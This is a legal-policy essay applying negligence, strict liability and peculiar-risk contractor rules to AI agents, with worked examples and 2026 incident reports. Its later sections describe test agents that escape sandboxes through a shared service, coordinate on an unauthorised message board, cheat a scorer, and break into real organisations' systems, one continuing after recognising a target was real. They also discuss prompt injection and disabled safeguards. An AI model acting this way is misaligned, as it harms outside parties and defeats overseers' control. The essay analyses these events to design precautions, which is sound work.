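Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care does not have to pay if she hits a pedestrian, so she has no financial reason to consider the small risk that each extra mile adds even when she drives carefully. She may go for a drive "on a mere whim" even though the expected harm to pedestrians is greater than her pleasure. Under strict liability, she would have to pay for any harm she caused, so she would drive only if the trip was worth more to her than the expected harm.

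The same thing happens with businesses, through their prices. If careful taxi firms do not pay for the pedestrians they injure, fares will be too low, people will take too many taxis, and more pedestrians will get hurt. The problem disappears when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they consider the danger when deciding whether to buy. The hospital's patients are not the laboratory's customers, so they do not get to make that decision.

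If each worm test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape even after every reasonable precaution, a laboratory that runs a thousand independent, equally careful tests has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. A court that looks only at the test that went wrong will find that the engineers were careful.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would struggle to assess. In his later article, Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. A victim may be unable to prove that the firm needed a newer one, so the firm can keep the old crane without much fear of a negligence claim. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it would have a reason to work out whether a new crane was worth the money.

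Shavell admits that strict liability has a matching weakness when victims can also affect the risk. A pedestrian who knows that the driver will pay has less reason to cut back on walking. Shavell proves that no liability rule of the usual kind can give both sides the right incentive, so the choice of rule depends on whose behaviour matters more. Hospitals can protect their networks better, but they can hardly stop treating patients to avoid worms, so the laboratory's behaviour matters more here.

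Gabriel Weil's argument that victims may be unable to name a missing precaution relies on the distinction between how carefully an activity is done and whether it is done at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model whose behaviour nobody can predict can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played somewhere without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

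Ramakrishnan is right that a court can condemn an activity altogether, but it is much harder to imagine one deciding that 400 worm tests were reasonable and the 401st was not. He accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver liable merely for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, even if it put more pedestrians at risk. He thinks social norms permit that choice but not the release of a dangerous model. Those norms are likely to be less clear about how many times a careful laboratory may repeat a test.

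### The arithmetic

Suppose a deployment would earn a firm $5 million but, without precautions, would cause expected harm of $10 million to other people. A precaution that costs $3 million would reduce the expected harm to $4 million.

Reasonable care includes the precaution, because it costs 3 and prevents harm of 6. Under negligence, the firm takes the precaution, owes nothing for the remaining harm, and gains 2, so it goes ahead with the deployment. But others bear the remaining harm of 4, so society as a whole loses 2. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay that 4 itself and lose 2, so it abandons the deployment. A negligence court could reach the same result only by deciding that the deployment was unreasonable even with the precaution.

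Now suppose the deployment also brings outsiders a benefit of 4 that the firm cannot charge for, perhaps by finding security flaws in widely used free software. Society now gains 2 overall, but under strict liability the firm still expects to lose 2, so it still abandons the deployment. The legal scholar Keith Hylton objects to strict liability for this reason, because it makes firms pay for all the harm they cause when they collect only part of the benefit they create.

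The objection is behind Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would withhold useful functions, such as answers about safe doses of a common medicine. He thinks it is especially strong for AI because a general-purpose technology tends to bring many benefits its maker cannot charge for. He adds that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

Shavell and Weil reply that the government should pay for the outside benefits directly. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell recommends "the combined use of strict liability and subsidies", and Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a subsidy of 4 would turn the firm's loss of 2 into a gain of 2, so the firm would go ahead.

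Ramakrishnan answers that the subsidy would have to be extremely precise. If the government gives the firm 4 for developing AI in general, the firm keeps the 4 whether or not it goes ahead with this deployment. The deployment would still lose 2, so the firm takes the money and abandons it. Only a payment tied to the deployment would change its decision. A frontier model answers so many kinds of question that no legislature could set a separate subsidy for each. He also points out that no such scheme is likely soon, and a judge has to decide the case with the subsidies that exist.

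This is convincing for ordinary uses such as medical questions, but less so for a short list of dangerous activities. A government that wants laboratories to study computer worms can give a grant for each approved test, much as governments already fund research on dangerous diseases. The subsidy reply therefore works best where the case for strict liability is strongest, if the law can identify those activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that it always can, because there is no sharp line between the ability to attack a power grid and the ability to find flaws in complicated code.

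### Rewarding competence without certifying it

Suppose instead that there is no outside benefit and a more competent firm considers the same deployment. It also spends 3 on precautions but uses them better, so the expected harm falls to 1. Under strict liability, this firm gains 1 and deploys, while the less competent firm doesn't deploy because it would lose 2.

| | Firm's gain under negligence | Firm's gain under strict liability | Society's gain |
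|---|---|---|---|
| Original firm | 2 | -2 | -2 |
| Original firm, with an outside benefit of 4 | 2 | -2 | 2 |
| More competent firm, no outside benefit | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under negligence, the firm gains 2 in every case and always goes ahead. Strict liability leads to the wrong decision when there is a large benefit to others, but it separates the competent firm from the less competent one without anyone having to appraise them, because each firm judges its own ability and pays if it is wrong. The FDA spent five years looking for a way to separate software companies by competence.

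The best answer to those who want the law to trust skilled developers is that a rule triggered by danger can still reward skill, because a skilled firm causes less harm and so pays less. But this depends on the firm knowing how skilled it is. If the less competent firm wrongly believes that it can reduce the harm to 1, it will go ahead expecting to gain 1. If the harm is frequent and small, the firm will soon discover its mistake from what it has to pay, but if the harm is a rare catastrophe, it may operate for years without finding out.

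### When the firm cannot pay

The arithmetic also assumes that the firm can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 10 is a 10 per cent chance of harm of 100, which the precaution reduces to 4 per cent, and the firm has only 40 to lose. Under strict liability without the precaution, the firm expects to pay 4 in damages and gain 1. With the precaution, it expects to pay 1.6 in damages on top of the 3 for the precaution, and gains only 0.4. It therefore goes ahead without the precaution, and society can expect to lose 5.

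Negligence does better here. If the firm takes the precaution, it owes nothing and gains 2, which is more than the 1 it would expect from skipping it. Society still loses 2, but that is better than losing 5. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main arguments against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing might save the company from bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

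He illustrates the point with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The risk of that damage is 2 per cent without safety measures, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
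|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can escape liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic regime. If the court insists on the comprehensive regime, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. When the possible harm is 40 times what a company is worth, neither strict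 liability nor negligence is enough by itself.

Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for critical AI events, meaning those that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would require them to insure against that liability. The law would cap the liability, but well above what developers could pay from their own assets. A developer that underestimates its own risks would then have to pay a premium every year instead of facing a remote chance of ruin.

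Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, model how accidents could happen and press for stricter rules, as American nuclear insurers do. The nuclear industry's own safety body, which shares best practice and inspects plants, once led to the removal of a company's chief executive by showing the board and the regulator warnings the company had ignored. Trout does not claim insurance can replace regulation, and accepts that the government would have to cover risks no insurer could take on.

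Compulsory insurance brings back the problem of measuring competence, because an insurer has to set a price. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be 4 for the ordinary firm and 1 for the more competent one. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both 2.5, each would lose 0.5 by deploying. Neither would deploy, even though the more competent firm's deployment would have left society better off.

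## When a routine AI task comes to need special precautions

An insurer that can't tell a skilled firm from an ordinary one can still find out whether the firm's AI agent can make payments or reach the internet. Facts like these allow one rule to account for both danger and competence. Under such a rule, a firm that chooses a suitable model and uses it with ordinary care may decide on its own precautions for routine risks, but everyone must take specified precautions against peculiar risks, however skilled they are.

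A precaution counts as named if someone can check that it is in place before the job starts. "Make a backup and restore it once before the update" meets this test, but "Take care with the customer database" does not.

The best argument for this combined position is that competence describes how people usually perform, and accidents happen when they perform worse than usual. In the tar kettle case, no check on the roofer would have predicted the fire, but anyone could have read the kettle's thermostat, which might have prevented it. Named precautions also add little work for a skilled team, since it has usually taken them already.

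The precautions against routine risks are too many and too ordinary to list, and nobody would read a statute on how to handle office email with care. Unlike rare catastrophes, mistakes in routine work usually do little harm, and people soon hear about them and improve.

To keep named precautions from becoming outdated, a rule can specify the required result where possible and let skilled developers choose the method, as with the worm test. It could also allow a different precaution if the team shows beforehand that the substitute protects outsiders at least as well.

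### How far the contractor cases apply

Applying the contractor cases to AI is an analogy, not settled law. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a legal agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and current AI agents cannot genuinely do so. They think someone who delegates a task to an AI agent could still be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. But they assume the delegator controls the agent closely enough to be vicariously liable for what it does, whereas the contractor cases concern hirers who lack that control.

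A model also differs from a contractor because it is not a legal person and cannot be negligent or repay the hirer. A firm that runs its own agent is more like a building owner who buys a roofing kettle and lays the roof himself, and who would be liable for his own carelessness without any special rule. The Restatement's sections also cover only physical harm, whereas most failures of office software cause losses of money, data or time. The comparison with contractors fits best when a firm pays another company to do a job and that company uses an agent, because the company is then an ordinary contractor.

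The contractor cases distinguish precautions a sensible person may leave to a competent worker from those they should insist on. That distinction always carries over to AI, and it works as a guide to conduct even where no court would apply the cases directly.

### Five tasks

In the tar kettle case, the California Court of Appeal set out four factors: whether the risk is foreseeable in the work as planned, whether it is part of the work, how great it is, and whether anyone can name definite precautions. Weighing them together gives these results for five jobs a firm might hand to an AI agent.

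| Task | Verdict | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | Routine | The sender reads each draft |
| Sending emails in bulk from a live account | Peculiar risk, but a mild one | The account blocks bulk sending until a person approves the text and the recipients |
| Updating software with access to a production system | Peculiar risk | The agent works on a copy, and a person releases the update after testing a way to undo it |
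| Searching one's own code for flaws | Routine | The agent gets a read-only copy, and few people see the results |
| Running an offensive security test on a connected network | Peculiar risk | The firm blocks every route to machines outside the test before it begins |

An agent that drafts emails will foreseeably get some prices wrong, as every writer does. But a draft has no effect until somebody sends it, and any careful office would read it first. Ramakrishnan cites efficient emailing as a generally useful ability that nobody could plausibly call abnormally dangerous.

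Now suppose the firm gives the same agent access to its live email account and asks it to tell 20,000 customers where to send their payments. A wrong account number would reach all of them before anyone at the firm had read it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses external email as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. By contrast, an agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can book another.

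Bulk email is the hardest of the five cases to decide. A peculiar risk need not be very great, and this one is easy to recognise and lacks the usual protection of a person reading each email. Still, businesses send bulk email every day, most mistakes in it are only embarrassing, and one could reasonably call a sending limit a routine precaution. Strict liability would be absurd here, but a sending limit is a modest requirement.

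A production system is the version of a piece of software that customers use. An agent that updates it could foreseeably take it offline or delete records, and this risk is part of the job because updating a system means changing it. The size of the risk depends on who relies on the system. A shop might lose a morning's sales, while a hospital might lose access to its patients' records. The precautions are standard among software engineers, which would make the risk routine under the Alaskan judges' approach. But roofers also knew the precautions for tar kettles, and their knowledge did not help the owners of the warehouse.

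Searching a firm's own code for flaws is less dangerous than it sounds. The model may well have crossed a capability threshold, since criminals want the same ability, but an agent that only reads a copy of the code and lists its weaknesses doesn't alter anything or touch anyone else's computer. The main danger is that the list leaks. This hardly matters to outsiders if the code is a small firm's invoicing program, but if it runs on millions of home routers, the list would be worth stealing and the company would need special precautions to protect it. The task also needs special precautions if the agent confirms a flaw by attacking a running system.

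In an offensive security test, a firm tells an AI agent to break into the firm's own network. If that network is connected to the internet, the agent may foreseeably attack someone else's machine. This risk is closely tied to the work, since the firm asked the agent to break in and the connection gives it a route to outside machines. The risk is also serious, because the other machine's owner never agreed to the test and the agent may act faster than anyone can follow.

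As a precaution, the firm can run the test on an isolated copy of the network. If it must test the real network, it can allow traffic only to a fixed list of addresses and have someone ready to cut the connection. Telling the agent to stay within the list is not enough. IMDA recommends technical limits over written instructions wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

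### What moves a task across the line

The same model could do all five jobs, so the differences come from how the firm sets it up. The most important difference is in permissions. An agent can damage a database only if it is allowed to write to it. Removing a permission changes the job, just as a roofer changes the job by choosing a roof that needs no hot tar. If the firm keeps the permission but requires a person's approval, it has taken a precaution, but the job is still dangerous.

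An agent connected to outside systems can damage them, and outsiders can manipulate the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads, which is known as prompt injection. If the agent can read incoming mail but not send anything, such an attack might produce a strange draft. If it can also send mail, a stranger might trick it into forwarding confidential files.

Ordinary care relies heavily on noticing and correcting mistakes, which doesn't work when the effects are irreversible, as with a payment to a thief or a deleted archive with no backup. Scale makes even small mistakes harder to correct. A clerk who misreads a stock figure may place one bad order before a colleague notices, but IMDA describes how a single inventory figure invented by an AI could spread through a supply chain and make later orders too large or too small.

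Switching off a model's safeguards can also make a routine task need special precautions. Security researchers often need a model that will write attack code, so developers may give them a version that refuses less. The refusals were a precaution, and without them the firm using the model has to take its own.

None of these facts alone determines whether a task needs special precautions. For example, an agent that permanently deletes temporary files does something irreversible but harmless. The firm should consider the worst the agent could do with all its permissions and connections, particularly if its goal is vague and it can choose its own steps.

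Comment b to section 413 of the Restatement includes dangers that arise from the work's character or "out of the place where it is to be done". A kettle is more dangerous a few feet from a warehouse than in an empty field. For an AI agent, the place is the computer system it works in, so a command that deletes every record is disastrous in the live database but harmless in a test copy.

An AI agent may not stay where a firm puts it to work. It might find a password in a file and use it to enter another machine, so the firm has to consider everywhere the agent could reach, even if it expects the agent to stay in one folder. This matters especially for agents that operate a browser and computer as a person would. A firm that considers only where the agent is supposed to work will treat too many jobs as routine.

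### Guidance that grades agents by task

Official guidance in 2026 has moved in the same direction. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, reports in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that its minister announced IMDA's framework at Davos in January. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary and that the framework applies to every organisation deploying agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them.

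Like the EU's exemptions for narrow tasks, IMDA's framework starts with the task. Its risk factors include how well the setting tolerates errors, what data the agent can access, whether it can change anything, whether those changes are reversible and how freely it can act. The organisation's own skill is not one of them. Skill matters later, when the organisation manages the risk through staff training and clear responsibilities.

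IMDA's example of a company that sorts tasks this way is Dayos, which sells automation software and uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then divided the requests into three tiers:

- The agent handles about 60 per cent by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
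- For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between programs, it finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it.
- It does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and updates to production systems.

This is close to the combined position, and Dayos is stricter than the table above about production systems because it keeps the agent out of those requests. But its treatment of password resets seems too relaxed. Dayos counts them as fully reversible, which is true when an employee has forgotten a password. If an impostor asks for the reset, though, changing the password again won't recover the files he has copied, and an audit may come too late. A better rule would require the system to confirm the person's identity before the agent can act.

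Security agencies have given similar advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the guidance warns organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It tells them to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Its audience includes government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, many of which presumably employ experts.

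Unlike the combined position, Singapore's IMDA framework leaves each organisation to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation would bear most of the loss, as with a muddled internal report. But in the offensive security test, much of the risk falls on people outside the firm, and the firm can too easily accept that risk on their behalf.

The framework also relies heavily on human approval, which it recommends for payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages. Approval is a clearly defined precaution, but it can weaken in practice because people who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves 300 requests at two seconds each has not really reviewed them.

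### Whether there is a line at all

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones in a principled way. He imagines a model that can carry out a multi-step attack on critical infrastructure by itself and could kill thousands of people. He supposes that this ability counts as abnormally dangerous, then asks how a court should classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code.

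He sees no deep distinction among finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and attacking infrastructure. Each is likely to cause more serious harm than the one before, so a developer needs more caution and a better justification as the danger rises. Negligence law already weighs these factors, and a court that drew a line between the tasks would still have to weigh them, but less openly.

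He objects to strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities, but his objection also applies to the line between routine and peculiar risks. That line can still be useful, although he is right that the danger rises by degrees. Driving also becomes more dangerous by degrees as speed increases, and a speed limit still gives drivers a rule to follow before they hit anyone.

A category tells developers in advance which precautions they must take. In a negligence case, a jury decides after the accident whether the firm should have isolated its network, but the engineer needs to know before she starts the test. If a rule requires isolation for offensive tests, she doesn't have to predict how a jury would weigh the test's benefits against its risks, and her manager can't easily persuade her that this particular test is safe enough.

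A line between tasks is also easier to draw than one between abilities. A model's skill at finding flaws improves gradually, but whether an agent has the password to the live account, or a test network has a route to the internet, is a yes-or-no question. Mistakes about where to draw the line are also less serious. Under the combined position, a misclassified firm has to take a precaution it could perhaps have skipped, whereas under strict liability it might have to pay for enormous harm despite taking every reasonable precaution.

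The weakness of this reply is that the word "peculiar" gives very little notice by itself, as the conflicting decisions about trenches show. Guessing how a court would apply four factors is hardly better for an engineer than guessing what a jury would call reasonable. The combined position therefore needs a published list of conditions and precautions. The four factors should guide the people who write the list and help with jobs it doesn't mention.

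A firm could also evade a list by having one agent find the flaws, another write the attack and a third launch it, and then claiming that each job is routine. Regulators would have to assess the combined result, as the European Commission does when an exempt component belongs to a larger system.

Ramakrishnan could accept much of this, since his defence of negligence concerns what courts should do until better regulation arrives. Courts could also use a list within negligence law, much as they already use safety statutes and industry standards. Ordinary negligence would still cover whatever the list left out.

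### When nobody can name a precaution

The fourth factor causes problems when people understand a danger least. In the Californian case about falling trees, the lack of any special precaution counted against liability. The same reasoning would make a new AI risk look routine because nobody yet knew how to prevent it. A firm could then face more liability for a danger engineers had studied for years than for one they had just discovered.

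Systems of several agents show how this could happen. IMDA warns that the agents' combined behaviour may be impossible to predict from testing each one separately. For instance, pricing agents at competing companies might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. It is hard to write a specific precaution against behaviour that nobody has seen.

But it is often possible to limit the damage without knowing the cause. A fire wall between two buildings works regardless of how the fire started. The joint guidance takes this approach. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it advises organisations to assume, until security practices and standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

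Under the fourth factor, general limits of this kind should therefore count as definite precautions. Even if nobody can say how a group of agents might fail, the firm can cap their spending, keep them off live systems and make sure it can undo their work. These limits will make some agents less useful, and some firms will bear the burden of guarding against failures that never happen. But the burden shrinks as people learn more, because firms can replace the general limits with narrower ones.

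Some jobs may not allow even that. An agent that has to act quickly on the open internet, with irreversible effects, can't be both contained and useful. If nobody can name a precaution or a limit, it is sensible to postpone the job or try a smaller version. A firm that goes ahead anyway is much closer to the blaster and the balloonist than to the roofer, and strict liability is the better rule for any resulting harm.

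### When everybody does it

Strict liability does not cover activities in common usage, which is a problem if dangerous abilities spread quickly, as Ramakrishnan expects. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that open-source models from China would within a year and a half have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's newest model.

Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability may become less attractive as a policy, because if criminals already have capable models, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. That is a good point about releasing models, but it matters little for how to run a security test, which needs the same isolation however many firms run such tests.

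The peculiar-risk rule can apply to common work. Hot-tar roofing was routine, but the California Court of Appeal still thought a jury could find a special danger in it. Wide use can therefore end strict liability for a task without ending the duty to take special precautions.

Comment b contrasts special dangers with "a normal, routine matter of customary human activity", such as driving. If most offices eventually let agents update their live systems, a court might say that this too had become customary. But the law doesn't leave road safety to each driver's competence alone. Drivers need licences, the law limits their speed, and cars must have working brakes and lights. Someone who hires a trucker can leave these precautions to him partly because the law already imposes them on every driver.

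The same could happen with AI agents. If every email service blocked bulk sending until a person approved it, and every system for updating live software kept a tested way to undo updates, a firm could safely treat both jobs as routine. This would be safe because the precautions had become standard and hard to switch off, not merely because many firms did the work.

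## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about relying on competent developers

In 2026, some of the world's most skilled AI developers ran tests in which a model was told to break into computers. They and their contractors largely chose the precautions themselves. Models from at least four companies broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. These cases are the closest thing so far to a trial of whether skilled developers can be left to decide how careful to be.

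### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack, so it switched off the safeguards that block attacks in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes could connect to a shared service for installing software, and that service could connect to the internet.

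OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service, got online and searched for answers. Some inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

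*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer.

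The sandbox was not obviously careless. OpenAI had tested it, and the escape depended on flaws nobody knew about. If that were the whole story, a defender of OpenAI could call the break-in bad luck. But OpenAI's technical report also describes several earlier chances to stop it:

- By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access.
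- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after agents had crashed the shared service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the cyber tests two days later, although the leaders of the response had not yet grasped that agents were communicating with one another.

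Monitoring was the clearest missing precaution. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious plans. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it improved those monitors after learning what had happened, so the July version might have done worse.

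OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block attacks, since they would have spoiled a test of how well a model attacks. That reason does not apply to a monitor, because monitoring the model would not change its score. OpenAI had the skill to build this precaution but did not use it on one of its most dangerous jobs. The claim that competent developers can choose their own precautions requires them to be good at both building precautions and using them.

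No legislator would have written a rule against agents leaving one another messages in a software service, because nobody outside OpenAI knew they could. But a rule that required developers to block every route to outside machines before an offensive test would have applied here, because the shared service was such a route. An inspector would have had to follow the connections past the sandbox, not just check that there was no direct one. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment.

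### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses the security of AI models.

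The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

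Anthropic lists the precautions that could have prevented this, none of which requires new research: checking every path to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly.

Models from three other developers also got online during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during one of these tests. A day later, Meta disclosed a similar incident involving Muse Spark 1.1. In May, Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems, guessing credentials in one case and using published ones in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

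All four developers had probably chosen their contractor well by ordinary standards, since Irregular specialises in this work. But because they had all chosen the same firm, its error affected all of them. Their own reputations for safety didn't make much difference either. The Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic a much better safety grade than Meta, and the error affected both.

The companies differ over who was at fault. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google also put the remedy on the contractor's side. Its head of security engineering told reporters that Google had worked with the testing firm to change the firm's processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility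 were ours alone".

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of a real company's name to "human oversight" and says Irregular made internet access available unintentionally. It also points out that Irregular had told the models which internal addresses to attack, and that they went outside them without any instruction to do so. Anthropic says the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look.

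### A worked analysis: is the developer liable for Irregular's mistake?

No court has applied the contractor rules to these incidents, and the Restatement's sections cover only physical harm, which nobody has reported here. But suppose one of the models had shut down a hospital's ventilators, and the injured patients had sued the developer that hired Irregular.

The patients would first have to show that the work carried a peculiar risk, which should not be hard. The job was to have a model break into computers with its usual safeguards switched off, and the obvious danger is that it breaks into the wrong ones. The obvious special precaution is to cut the test off from the internet.

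Under section 413, a court would ask whether the developer had required that precaution in the contract or otherwise taken reasonable care to arrange it. The contracts are not public. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, so it evidently assumed somebody had arranged this. But it also says there was a misunderstanding, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with customers. This suggests the two companies had not settled the point clearly enough, which would help the patients. A developer would probably win on section 413 if it could produce a clause requiring isolation and proof that it had asked Irregular to confirm the isolation.

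That would not protect it under section 416, which makes the hirer liable if the contractor negligently fails to take the special precautions. The patients would have to prove that Irregular was negligent. Irregular can argue that it worked under pressure, typically with 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the attacks were rare and came late in long runs. But it writes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. A jury could easily find negligence on that evidence.

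The developer's remaining defence is that the negligence was collateral. Its lawyer would say that it ordered a sealed test from a specialist, and the specialist left a connection open by accident. The lawyer would argue that reaching a stranger's computer is not a normal risk of a sealed test, and that nobody would expect an expert firm to make such an elementary mistake. On this view, the open connection is like the saw with the broken guard in *Stark*, faulty equipment that could turn up on any job. The lawyer could add that isolating a network is as routine for a company that tests dangerous models as maintaining brakes is for a trucker, so the developer could leave it to Irregular. The Alaskan judges who treated an icy roof as an ordinary hazard for roofers might well agree.

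The patients' lawyer would answer that the test needed sealing only because it was dangerous. The owner in the tar kettle case could also have said that he ordered a roof laid with a properly heated kettle, but the Californian judges did not accept that kind of argument. Like the overheated asphalt, the open connection was a failure to guard against the danger that made the work special. The Restatement's example of collateral negligence differs because the contractor, by using explosives instead of a bulldozer, introduces a new danger that the hirer never ordered.

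Irregular's choice of a name is a better candidate for collateral negligence, because it was an odd clerical slip. But the name would have been harmless on a sealed network, and it played no part in two of Anthropic's three incidents.

The AI developer also knew far more than most hirers. It had built the model, knew something about the model's ability to attack, and knew that the usual safeguards were off. In the drafters' comparison, it is much closer to the property developer than to the widow who hires a builder.

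The patients have the better argument under California's version of the rule. They would probably lose under the English test from *Biffa*, because a properly sealed test is not exceptionally dangerous. In Australia, a developer that had carefully chosen a competent contractor would have a good defence. A developer that lost in California could claim the money back from Irregular, if Irregular could pay.

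The defence would be weaker still if the developer had agreed to the internet connection. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need one, because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. The institute told the agents which networks to attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. It later identified 19 events outside the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The connection was part of the plan for that test, so a hirer could hardly call its dangers collateral.

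According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers after three days, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's problem had gone unnoticed from April until late July. Both organisations had expertise, so the contrast suggests that monitoring mattered more, although the two tests were different and the institute's incidents may have been easier to spot.

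### A harmless question about medical spending

All of these tests were obviously dangerous, so a rule triggered by dangerous tasks would have covered them. The breach of an Australian government website in June would be harder to cover with such a rule. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had asked an agent in an internal test to find information online about public spending on medicine, not to attack anything.

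The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the portal's block on certain information. It got aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

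Nobody would have put looking up health statistics on a list of dangerous tasks. OpenAI's technical report also traces the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in to ordinary training tasks in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, and it tried to break through the shared service to reach them. The danger came from a capable, persistent agent meeting an obstacle, which can happen on almost any task.

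This is strong evidence against a trigger for safety obligations based only on the assigned task, but weaker evidence against one that also takes the agent's set-up into account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent at the Medicare portal could reach outside systems and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Both facts were available before the agent started work.

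But counting those facts makes the category much wider. Many firms let agents do research online, and requiring special precautions for all of that work would make them routine. Covering only agents that lack the usual safeguards narrows the category again, because most firms use the public versions of models, which have them. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its public products. A sensible trigger would therefore cover any agent that can hack, can reach other people's systems and lacks the usual safeguards, whatever its owner has asked it to do. This trigger is partly a capability threshold. The assigned task still matters for a job like ExploitGym, but it cannot be the only test.

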